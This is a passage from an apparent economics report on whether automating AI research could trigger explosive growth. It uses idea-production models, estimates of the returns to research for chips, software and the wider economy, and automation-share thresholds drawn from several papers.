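E is research effort, for example the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much their total output rises when more of them work at the same time. It is below one if they duplicate each other's work. β now measures only how quickly ideas get harder to find.

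Growth stays constant if the boost from additional researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The boost grows at λ times the growth rate of E, and the difficulty at β times the growth rate of S. Setting the two equal gives

growth of S = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E = r × growth of E

where r is the returns to research. Unlike growth at β = 0, this steady path doesn't depend on a coincidence. If technology grows faster than r times the research workforce, ideas get harder more quickly than new researchers can compensate for, and growth slows down again. If it grows more slowly, the opposite happens.

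Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the research workforce grows, not on its size. A one-time doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress only for a time. Jones concludes that the long-run rate depends only on things economists usually take as given, such as population growth. If r is 1, technology can grow at Moore's Law pace only while the number of researchers doubles every two years. At that rate, in a country where one worker in a thousand does research, every worker would have to be a researcher after 20 years.

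### Replacing the researchers

AI could lift this limit, because the number of AI researchers depends on the technology that they are improving. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the condition for AI software. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of computer chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

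growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

This is the first equation with β replaced by β − λ. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β (r > 1), holds steady if they are equal (r = 1) and slows down if λ is smaller (r < 1). Explosive growth no longer requires ideas to get easier to find. The 67-year example could describe a technology with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, where ideas keep getting harder to find but the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to more than make up for it.

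The derivation includes the number of researchers but not their ability. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as roughly a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, in which case gains in ability would matter more than the equation allows.

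The derivation also ignores the computing power that experiments need. Including it could make the condition much stricter. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that if more researchers can't easily make up for limited computing power, β itself has to be negative. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers it plausible that returns are high enough but finds the evidence inconclusive.

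Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly software progress could accelerate. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of published estimates for three subfields of AI research, and assume that software improvements now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

The estimate of 17 months for a tenfold speed-up is sensitive to its inputs. With the nine-month doubling time implied by Cunningham and colleagues' comparison with GPT-2, the speed-up would take almost three years. The value of λ is also suspiciously high, since anything above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the speed-up would take 23 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β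 determines how quickly.

The starting speed matters even more. AI software already improves much faster than Moore's Law, so a modest exponent produces an explosion within two years. With the same exponent, a technology that starts by growing 3% a year would take 78 years to reach the pace of Moore's Law.

Progress that is slowing down can still be fast, because full automation would add an enormous number of researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

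Suppose a jump of this kind brought some technology to Moore's Law pace overnight, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1, so that r is only 0.7. The growth rate would then start to fall, but it would take almost ten years to halve, and by then the technology would be ten times as good. Returns below one therefore rule out self-sustaining acceleration but can still allow a decade of very fast growth.

### When the whole economy is in the loop

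Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the same reasoning to an economy in which machines do all the research and people save part of their output to build more machines. Better technology raises output, so people build more machines, which do more research. In this model, technology and output become infinite at a finite date if β is below 1. Because λ = 1, this is the same condition as before, that r exceeds 1.

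Explosive growth may not even require full automation. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. If a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, their condition becomes

r × share of research tasks automated ÷ (1 − share of production tasks automated) > 1

The original proof contained an error, but Philip Trammell has since corrected it, and the condition still holds. If machines do a third of production tasks, close to capital's share of income today, and r is 1, growth explodes once machines do more than two thirds of research. If r is one third, then even with all research automated, machines would have to do more than two thirds of production tasks for growth to explode.

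The result changes if the elasticity is below one, which Aghion and colleagues consider the natural case. Human researchers are then a bottleneck until machines can do every research task, and a single round of automation improves technology without permanently raising its growth rate. The growth rate can stay constant, even if β is not zero, if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The same number of people then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a growing research workforce. This works only as long as some tasks are left for people.

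Aghion and colleagues argue that AI's effect on β depends on why ideas get harder to find. Part of the reason may be that people have to learn so much before they can find new ones, and AI could get around that. Ideas may also be running out, in which case AI would be better at searching but there would be no new ideas left to find.

### The time between generations

All these equations assume that an improvement speeds up research the moment someone discovers it. In practice, a developer must first build the improvement into a new system, then train and test that system. Ord calls the time this loop takes the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

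If every generation takes the same amount of time, only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so technology can't become infinite by then, however strong the feedback is. Growth can still accelerate without limit. In one of Ord's examples, a feedback rule that makes technology infinite at a finite date in continuous time produces only doubly exponential growth in fixed steps, which is still faster than any exponential.

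Progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI takes over the work of keeping Moore's Law going. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. These intervals add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite. If generation times instead shrank in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum would grow without limit and progress would never reach infinity, no matter how much each generation improved on the last.

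This problem appears early in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. The third twofold improvement in software takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks, but they note that training a frontier model can take three months or more. Developers could partly get around this by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained or by speeding up training, but nobody knows how much that would help.

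Ord thinks that generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Some loops take seconds, such as improving the software that surrounds a model, but they probably run out of useful improvements if the model itself stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Suppose the generation time reaches a floor and each generation improves on the last by the same percentage. Growth then stops accelerating and settles at

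growth rate = ln(1 + improvement per generation) ÷ generation time

where ln is the natural logarithm. Yearly generations that each improve by 41% would match Moore's Law, and so would monthly generations that each improve by 3%. Ord describes an explosion of this kind in phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, accelerates while AI shortens the generation time, continues at a much faster exponential rate, and finally levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

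This is the most natural route from recursive self-improvement to a steady high growth rate, but it depends heavily on the assumption that every generation brings the same percentage gain. If r is above 1 and the equation for AI research otherwise holds, each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last. A minimum generation time would then keep growth from becoming infinite in finite time, but growth would still accelerate. It would settle at a steady rate only if something else held the percentage gain per generation constant.

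It is also hard to tell from data which path AI is on. Ord points out that monthly gains of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would never lead to infinity if the pattern continued, though they might look like the start of an explosion that would. The apparent path also depends on the scale. Progress in computer chess looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard scale for chess players, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Some measures could become infinite without anything dramatic happening. For example, if a system reaches 100% reliability on a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes on those tasks becomes infinite.

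### A reproduction number for AI progress

In an epidemic, the reproduction number is how many people each infected person goes on to infect, and the disease spreads if it is above one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here, *a* is how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and integration into the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above one and fade if R is below one.

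If the whole gain survives and the other two quantities are constant, R is the same as r, with a in place of λ and σ in place of β. The useful addition is χ, the fraction of each gain that carries over to the next system. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, r is about 1.4, so progress would accelerate only if χ were at least 72%. Slow human review or a shortage of computers for experiments could push it below that.

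Burtsev also finds that delay limits how quickly gains build up. When research is very fast, an additional gain multiplies by at most R in each development cycle. With R at 1.4 and a six-month cycle, the gain can't quite double in a year, however much a company spends. More spending speeds up progress without changing R, so fast progress isn't evidence that AI research has become self-amplifying. Research can also become self-amplifying some time before anyone notices a change in speed.

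AI companies learn from each other, which can matter as much as what happens inside any one of them. If two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances, their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so together they are self-amplifying even though neither would be alone.

Finally, R falls as a technology approaches its limits, because further progress gets harder. Burtsev simulated this with a fixed ceiling and a six-month delay. Without feedback, AI gets halfway to the ceiling in 24 years. Burtsev chose that figure to match expert surveys on when human-level AI will arrive.

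| Strength of feedback (a) | Highest R | Years to get halfway | Years to get four fifths of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Even feedback far too weak to amplify itself brings the second milestone forward by 22 years, and the results don't change abruptly as R crosses one. Nobody has measured a, so its values here are illustrative and the table can't be used to predict dates. The table does suggest that focusing on whether R is above or below one can distract from how strong the feedback is.

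### How large could a software surge be?

The ceiling determines how much an acceleration achieves before it ends. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated a surge from better software alone, after AI has taken over AI research. They estimated about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

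The ceiling is the weakest part of this estimate. The researchers estimated it by asking various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then having others review the answers. One author later agreed with critics that the true uncertainty is much wider than in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

The growth path that Chan and colleagues calculated gives a sense of how much the ceiling matters. Suppose software follows that path until it suddenly hits a limit:

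| Limit on software improvement | Time to reach it | Time at today's steady pace | Top speed relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 13 months | 18 months | 3 times |
| 1,000-fold | 18 months | 45 months | 15 times |
| 1,000,000-fold | 19 months | 90 months | 220 times |

Full automation would bring AI progress forward by only five months if the ceiling is low, but would fit more than seven years of software progress into about a year and a half if it is high. Returns would probably decline gradually before the limit, so progress would actually peak at a lower speed and the final gains would take longer. But in all three cases the surge is over within two years. Software could then sustain fast economic growth only if the surge had also sped up something with a higher ceiling, such as chip-making or research in the rest of the economy.

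## How quickly do new ideas get harder to find?

Whether a surge can sustain itself depends on r, the returns to research, which researchers have to estimate from the record of human research. Jones's equation suggests a simple method. On a steady path, technology grows r times as fast as research effort, so

r = growth of technology ÷ growth of research effort

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year and the research effort behind it by about 6.8% a year, both as continuous rates. For chips, r, the ratio of these two rates, is therefore about 5. The industry had to increase its research effort by only about 15% for each doubling of the transistor count.

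### Eighteen times the effort

Bloom and colleagues calculated the figure for effort by adding up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment worldwide, then dividing the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is roughly the number of graduates the money could have hired. Because the measure is based on spending rather than headcount, it includes laboratory equipment and gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as firms pay them less.

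By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold while transistor counts kept growing at the same rate. Jones's equation gives a rough idea of what would have happened if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. With λ = 1 and r = 5, by 2014 transistor counts would have been doubling only every eight years, and they would have risen about 1,000-fold over the whole period instead of 3 million-fold.

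It is hard to decide which spending to count. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were, so much of its later research probably had little to do with Moore's Law. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of adjusting for this:

| What counts as research effort | Rise, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending weighted by each firm's share of chip patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.2 |
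| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad measure, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel row is misleading because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Even so, r stays well above 1. The early data may also leave out firms that have since disappeared, in which case effort grew more slowly than it seems and r is higher. Any growth in help from other fields, such as materials science, would make the industry's own research look more productive than it was.

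### The whole economy

Returns are much lower for the American economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues measured its research effort as investment in "intellectual property products", again divided by graduate wages. This investment is mostly research and development but also includes software, films and books. Effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth fell by almost half.

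If TFP grew by 1.65% a year on average, dividing by 4.3% gives r = 0.38. But this simple ratio is only right when technology grows at a constant rate. Here the growth rate itself was shrinking by about 0.8% a year, so ideas were getting harder to find faster than new researchers could make up for. With λ = 1, the correction is to add the two rates:

r = 1.65% ÷ (4.3% + 0.8%) = 0.32

At this value, doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by only a quarter, and doubling TFP takes almost nine times the effort.

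Returns are much higher for chips because chips improved much more as research productivity (growth per researcher) fell. Transistor counts doubled more than 21 times while research productivity in chips fell 18-fold. For the whole economy, TFP doubled less than twice while research productivity fell 41-fold. Research productivity therefore fell far less per doubling in chips, even though it fell faster per year, by 6.8% compared with 5.1% for the whole economy.

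Some economists have argued that economy-wide figures are misleading. A growing economy makes more kinds of products, so the number of researchers per product and their productivity might both stay constant. Bloom and colleagues tested this by studying individual products. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85% of the firms in their sample. This is strong evidence against constant research productivity, though they could only study cases with good data. For example, they had to leave out the falling price of light because they couldn't work out which research on generators, bulbs and LEDs to count.

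The value of 0.32 is less certain than the general finding. TFP growth is whatever growth remains after accounting for labour and capital, so errors in any of the other figures end up in it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives an example from China. One study put China's TFP growth at 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004, while another set of GDP figures implies TFP growth of around zero. With the second set, r would also be close to zero, however much research China did.

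### Estimates for software

The returns to software research matter most for recursive self-improvement, because AI developers can run better software on the chips they already have. Most central estimates of these returns are close enough to 1 that measurement errors could change the conclusion.

Among other cases, Erdil and colleagues examine Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that its developers have updated frequently since 2013. Its progress is unusually easy to measure because researchers can compare how much computation different versions need to play equally well. However, much of the improvement came in a single jump in 2020, when the developers added neural networks. Erdil and colleagues show that different assumptions about the random part of progress can substantially change the estimate of r.

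Effort is harder to measure. One could count only the people working on leading chess engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, and this makes r look smaller. Intel's research budget poses the same problem.

Erdil and colleagues also report that often no measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. This is because the data are too noisy to reveal much about r, not because research is useless. Estimates of r therefore depend heavily on what the researcher assumed beforehand.

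Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects Epoch AI's central estimates of r for five kinds of software. They are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The estimate for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, is the most relevant to modern AI.

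Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.8, with the highest for language models. But the number of papers is a poor measure of effort because it leaves out people who train models without publishing. It also misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as residual connections, a technique from computer vision that language models depend on.

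So Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. In continuous rates, its computing power grew by 130% a year and its staff by 85%. They assumed that computing makes up about two thirds of research costs and weighted the two growth rates accordingly:

growth of effort = 0.67 × 130% + 0.33 × 85% = 115%

They estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a continuously compounded growth rate of 110%, so r is about 0.95. The weights have little effect, since r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 for any computing share they consider plausible (59% to 75%). A bigger problem is that OpenAI also uses ideas from academic research. Academic staff and computing power probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

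Forethought gets a higher figure by starting with the estimate for computer vision and adding what it leaves out. Better prompting, fine-tuning and supporting software multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, might raise it by another factor of two. Eth and Davidson's best guess is therefore between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stops growing, because researchers could run fewer experiments. The lower range applies to a surge from software alone. Both factors of two are rough judgements, so this estimate is much less solid than the one for chips.

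| Technology | Measure of effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | Research spending ÷ wages | 0.32 |
| Computer chess | Varies with the definition of the field | 0.8 |
| Language models, from OpenAI's growth | Staff and computing power | 0.95 |
| Computer vision | Number of researchers in the field | 1.4 |
| Three areas of AI | Number of papers | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| AI software, with Forethought's adjustments | Mixed | 1 to 4 |
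| Computer chips | Research spending ÷ wages | 5 |

Most of the AI estimates also track the computation needed to *train* a model, whereas the theory requires the computation needed to *run* one, because the number of AI researchers depends on it. Eth and Davidson expect the computation needed to run a model to fall at roughly the same rate, and point out that developers can use the training computation they save to build more capable models. That may well raise r further, but nobody has a good measure of how much more research a more capable model does.

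### How fast do algorithms improve?

The other half of the calculation, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of a 3-fold and a 3.5-fold gain per year, and a more recent one of 10-fold. The 10-fold figure is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. With the growth in effort that Ho and Whitfill calculated for OpenAI, these rates give very different returns:

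| Yearly gain in efficiency | Continuous rate | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 69% | 0.60 |
| 3-fold | 110% | 0.95 |
| 3.5-fold | 125% | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 230% | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 391% | 3.4 |

So even with perfect data on research effort, it would be unclear whether r is above 1.

Researchers have two main ways to measure gains in AI software efficiency. They can pick a level of capability and track the least computation any model has needed to reach it, or they can fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Trends from the first method often rest on a handful of models, and some imply an absurd 30,000-fold gain per year. The second method needs stronger assumptions. Epoch AI assumed in one estimate that all companies have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower.

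Neither method fully captures improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason step by step, because companies publish little about how much computation they use for this. That could make the estimates too low. But developers can also tune models to do well on popular tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

The visible changes in AI software also can't easily explain a 10-fold gain in efficiency per year. At that rate, the language model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their basic designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI thinks better training data accounts for much of the difference. A small model can learn from the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and used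 3% of the computation. Distillation improves efficiency, but someone first has to train the larger model, so the technique alone helps followers catch up more than it advances the frontier.

### Progress that appears only at large scale

Another explanation is that some ideas save more computation in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In small training runs of 10^15 operations, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. In runs thirty times as large, it was 26 times as efficient. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations, roughly the size of the largest training runs in their data, gives a total gain of over 20,000-fold.

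Nearly all of this gain came from two ideas: the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, a better way of dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. The other innovations tested contributed little, and their benefits didn't grow with scale.

This matters for r because a company can get more out of an old idea by buying more chips. In these experiments, each thirtyfold increase in computation roughly quadrupled the transformer's advantage. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training computation has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. If the pattern continued at larger scales, the transformer's measured advantage would have nearly doubled every year without any new ideas. Dividing all of that growth by the growth in research effort would greatly overstate how productive research was.

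Progress also looks very different depending on who measures it. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as a gain of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If effort grew at OpenAI's rate, those gains would imply r of 0.35 and 0.80. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power would make it harder both to benefit from known ideas and to discover new ones.

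These results are important but far from settled. The largest LSTM in the experiments used less than 10^17 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates the trend by about a factor of a million. The experiments also leave out better data and improvements made after the main training run. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which would be surprising if most progress depended on scale. Better data probably explains the improvement more easily.

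### Would AI researchers face the same returns?

All of these estimates describe research by people, sometimes with some help from AI. To apply them to automated research, Cunningham and colleagues assume that human researchers, AI researchers and experiments combine into a single quantity of effort, and that progress responds to it in the same way as before. They also assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, which gives r = 1. But effort may already be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster and efficiency still only triples each year, r would be below 1.

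Returns to research could be higher for AI than for people. AI could avoid the long training that human researchers need, which seems to be getting longer. Bloom and colleagues cite evidence that inventors now get their first patents at a later age and work in larger teams. Companies that expand quickly also have to hire less talented people, whereas copies of a model are all equally good.

But identical copies may have the same ideas and repeat each other's work. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort even among human researchers, meaning that λ is well below 1. This is another reason to doubt the value of 1.4 that Chan and colleagues use. A low λ would matter more for AI than it has for people, because automation could add millions of researchers at once.

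The limited range of the data is a more basic problem. Jones designed the equation for economies where research effort grows by a few percent a year, but automation could multiply effort by a thousand or more within a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that with enough researchers, the equation predicts almost instant progress. But researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others.

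Past researchers also had more computing power every year. Forethought suggests that each increase may have made new easy discoveries possible, and that these would stop coming if the stock of chips stayed fixed. A fixed stock of chips would also limit the number of experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research effort. If only the number of researchers grew, the effective r would be a third of the measured value, which would put all of their estimates of r below 1.

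AI may also speed up some kinds of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster on a given chip. Some of these improvements can yield only limited gains. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, perfect code could only double its speed. Historical estimates of r average over many kinds of improvement, so they could be too high for a research effort that concentrates on the kinds that are easiest to automate.

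Finally, r has to fall as software approaches its ceiling, though Eth and Davidson doubt that the ceiling is close. They expect the first AI able to automate AI research to need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests plenty of room to improve. The brain shows that greater efficiency is possible, but it gives little indication of how much research it would take to get there.

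Better evidence would have to come from experiments. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve AI software. They also suggest testing whether ideas that work in small models still work in large ones. These experiments would show directly how much adding researchers helps when the number of chips stays the same. But a test at the frontier needs as much computing power as training a frontier model, so only a few companies could run it.

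## How much automation of research would bring the economy to Moore's Law pace?

Returns to research measure how much progress extra effort produces, and the amount of effort AI adds depends on how much of the research it can do. Aghion and colleagues found that growth can become explosive before machines do all the work, but their model has a single kind of research for the whole economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives each kind of research its own returns. This matters because extra effort has produced far more progress in chips than in the rest of the economy.

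### Four sectors and the loops between them

The model has four sectors. Three do research, one on AI software, one on computer chips and one on everything else, from drugs to farming. The fourth produces goods and services. In each sector, AI does a fraction f, the *automation share*, of the tasks that people used to do, and people do the rest.

AI labour is the total amount of work that AI systems can do. It has three ingredients:

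AI labour = software efficiency × chip performance per dollar × spending on chips

If all three double, AI labour rises eightfold. On a steady path, spending on chips is a constant share of output, so a richer economy runs more AI.

Suppose AI does 10% of the tasks in every sector and AI labour rises by 1%. Research effort then rises by 0.1% in each research sector. The long-run effect on technology depends on r, which is 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research, in line with the historical estimates.

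| Where the extra AI works | Long-run effect of 1% more AI labour | With f = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | Software efficiency rises by 1 × f | 0.10% |
| Chip research | Chip performance per dollar rises by 5 × f | 0.50% |
| General research | Output rises by 0.53 × f | 0.05% |
| Production | Output rises by f | 0.10% |

General research has a coefficient of 0.53 instead of 0.32 because a more productive economy also builds more machines. Dividing 0.32 by labour's share of income, about 0.6, gives 0.53.

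All four effects increase AI labour again. The first two do so directly, because better software and better chips let the same money run more AI workers. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. The last two form the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more chips. With f at 10%, the original 1% increase leads to another 0.75% or so, then 0.57%, and so on. Each round is smaller than the last, so the process dies out, with a total increase of about 4%, or four times the original.

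Growth explodes if each round is larger than the one before:

f in production + 1 × f in software + 5 × f in chips + 0.53 × f in general research > 1

If f is the same everywhere, the left side is 7.53 × f, which exceeds one when f is above 13.3%. In the table below, this threshold and those for software and chips come from Davidson and colleagues. The other rows follow from the same formula.

| Sectors in which AI takes over tasks | Automation share at which growth explodes |
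|---|---|
| All four | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Chip research alone | 20% |
| Production and general research | 65% |
| Software research alone | About 100% |
| General research alone | Never |

Automating general research can't cause an explosion by itself, because even full automation brings the sum to only 0.53. Software research alone is right on the boundary, so small errors in its r would change whether automating it is enough. Automating a task in chip research contributes far more to an explosion than automating one in any other sector.

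The 13% threshold is harder to meet than it seems. With an elasticity of substitution of one, a task's weight is its share of labour costs, so AI would have to take over work that earns 13% of wages in every sector, including construction and nursing. It would also have to do that work completely, with no person checking each result. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list fast, economy-wide automation first among five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth. Although they think AI capabilities are already exploding, they doubt this assumption. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on the same framework, conclude that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet self-sustaining.

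### How much depends on chips

Chip research accounts for two thirds of the 7.53, so the low threshold depends mainly on that field's r of 5. The value comes from four decades of shrinking transistors, and that progress has since slowed.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) starts from the same r of 5 and makes three adjustments. People's thinking makes up perhaps 60% of the inputs to chip research, and equipment and materials make up the rest, so doubling only the thinking gives an r of about 3. Better chips also allow developers to train more capable models, which might roughly double r to about 6. Returns probably fall as engineers use up the easiest improvements, which lowers r to about 4. These adjustments are all rough guesses, and the one for more capable models may not belong in a model that counts only the amount of AI labour.

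| r for chip research | Threshold with equal automation in all sectors |
|---|---|
| 5 | 13% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 0 (chips stop improving) | 40% |

Even if chips never improved again, growth could explode in this model once AI did 40% of the work everywhere. The threshold would then depend mostly on production and software.

Forethought instead asks whether progress in one of these loops would keep accelerating if AI did all the work in it. It also separates designing better chips from manufacturing them with robots.

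| Loop with full automation | Forethought's view of r | Chance of sustained acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | 65% |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | Sum of the two | 75% |
| All three | Sum of the three | 90% |

These are judgements about AI progress, not economic output, and they leave out regulation and any decision to slow down. The 65% for chip technology is surprisingly low given a central r of 4. Forethought gives weight to experts who believe that current chipmaking methods are approaching fundamental limits, while the model by Davidson and colleagues has no such limits.

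The combined chances are also lower than the separate odds would suggest, because Forethought expects the loops to succeed or fail together. If extra intelligence turned out to help research little, for example, every loop would be weaker. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of the first two sustained acceleration would be about 83%, and the chance that at least one of all three did would be 97%.

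Chip production looks like the loop most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot technology pushes r above 1. But it is also the slowest loop, so it would take the longest to affect growth. New software can spread in days, while a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI.

### How soon growth would explode

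Davidson and colleagues simulated what happens if AI suddenly takes over a given share of tasks and that share then stays constant. In their main case, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors, and output becomes infinite after about six years.

| Automation share | Sum in the explosion condition | Years until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% in software, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | 6 |
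| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | 9 |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | 16 |

Growth explodes sooner in the first case than in the second, even though the first has a lower sum. This is probably because software efficiency already triples every year, so feedback that runs mainly through software compounds quickly, while chips and general technology respond more slowly. The sum determines whether growth explodes, but the date depends on which technology the feedback mainly runs through.

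Output growth would pass Moore's Law pace before the singularity. A simplified version of the equations, with λ = 0.7 and capital that keeps up with output, gives dates close to the simulated ones for the first two cases. In the main case of this simplified version, output grows by 11% in the first year, and growth reaches 35% a year after about three and a half years. The economy would therefore grow faster than Moore's Law for about the last two years before the singularity, if nothing slowed it down.

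Anton Korinek, one of the four economists behind the model, says in an interview with Cole (2026), *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, that full automation of AI research might lead to a growth explosion "within as little as three years". That is the fast end of a range, whereas the six-year figure results from one particular set of inputs. Neither is a forecast, and both periods start only when the automation is complete.

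Dates like these deserve little confidence. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that a deterministic growth law can't show how uncertain its singularity date is, or how deployment delays would change it. The paper cites an example from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population data and got an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population had followed such a curve for a long time, and Forethought lists doubling times that fell from 1,100 years to 40. But growth slowed in the decades after the prediction, and the date passed without a singularity.

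The form of the equation also makes these models more likely to produce an explosion. Returns diminish at the same proportional rate however advanced the technology is, so diminishing returns alone can never stop progress. Ord calls this a by-product of the simple power law, and real software and chips do have limits.

### Steady growth at Moore's Law pace

Below the threshold, the model settles into steady growth, and the growth rate depends on f. This makes it possible to calculate how much automation would produce exactly the pace of Moore's Law. The figures that follow are a calculation from the paper's equations, not results that Davidson and colleagues report. With the same automation share in every sector and continuous rates throughout,

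growth of AI labour = 1.50 × (1 − f) ÷ (1 − 7.53 × f)

growth of output = 0.031 × (1 − f) + 1.53 × f × growth of AI labour

The 1.50 is the growth rate of AI labour without any help from AI. Software contributes 110 percentage points, chips contribute 37, and economic growth adds 3 by paying for more chips. The contribution from chips is close to the present rate of improvement in AI chips, about 40% in continuous terms. Dividing 1.50 by 1 − 7.53 × f adds the feedback from AI's own help.

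At an automation share of 7%, AI labour grows by 295% a year and output by about 34.5%, almost exactly the pace of Moore's Law. AI workers in production contribute 21 percentage points of that output growth, AI in general research contributes 11, and human workers and researchers contribute only 3.

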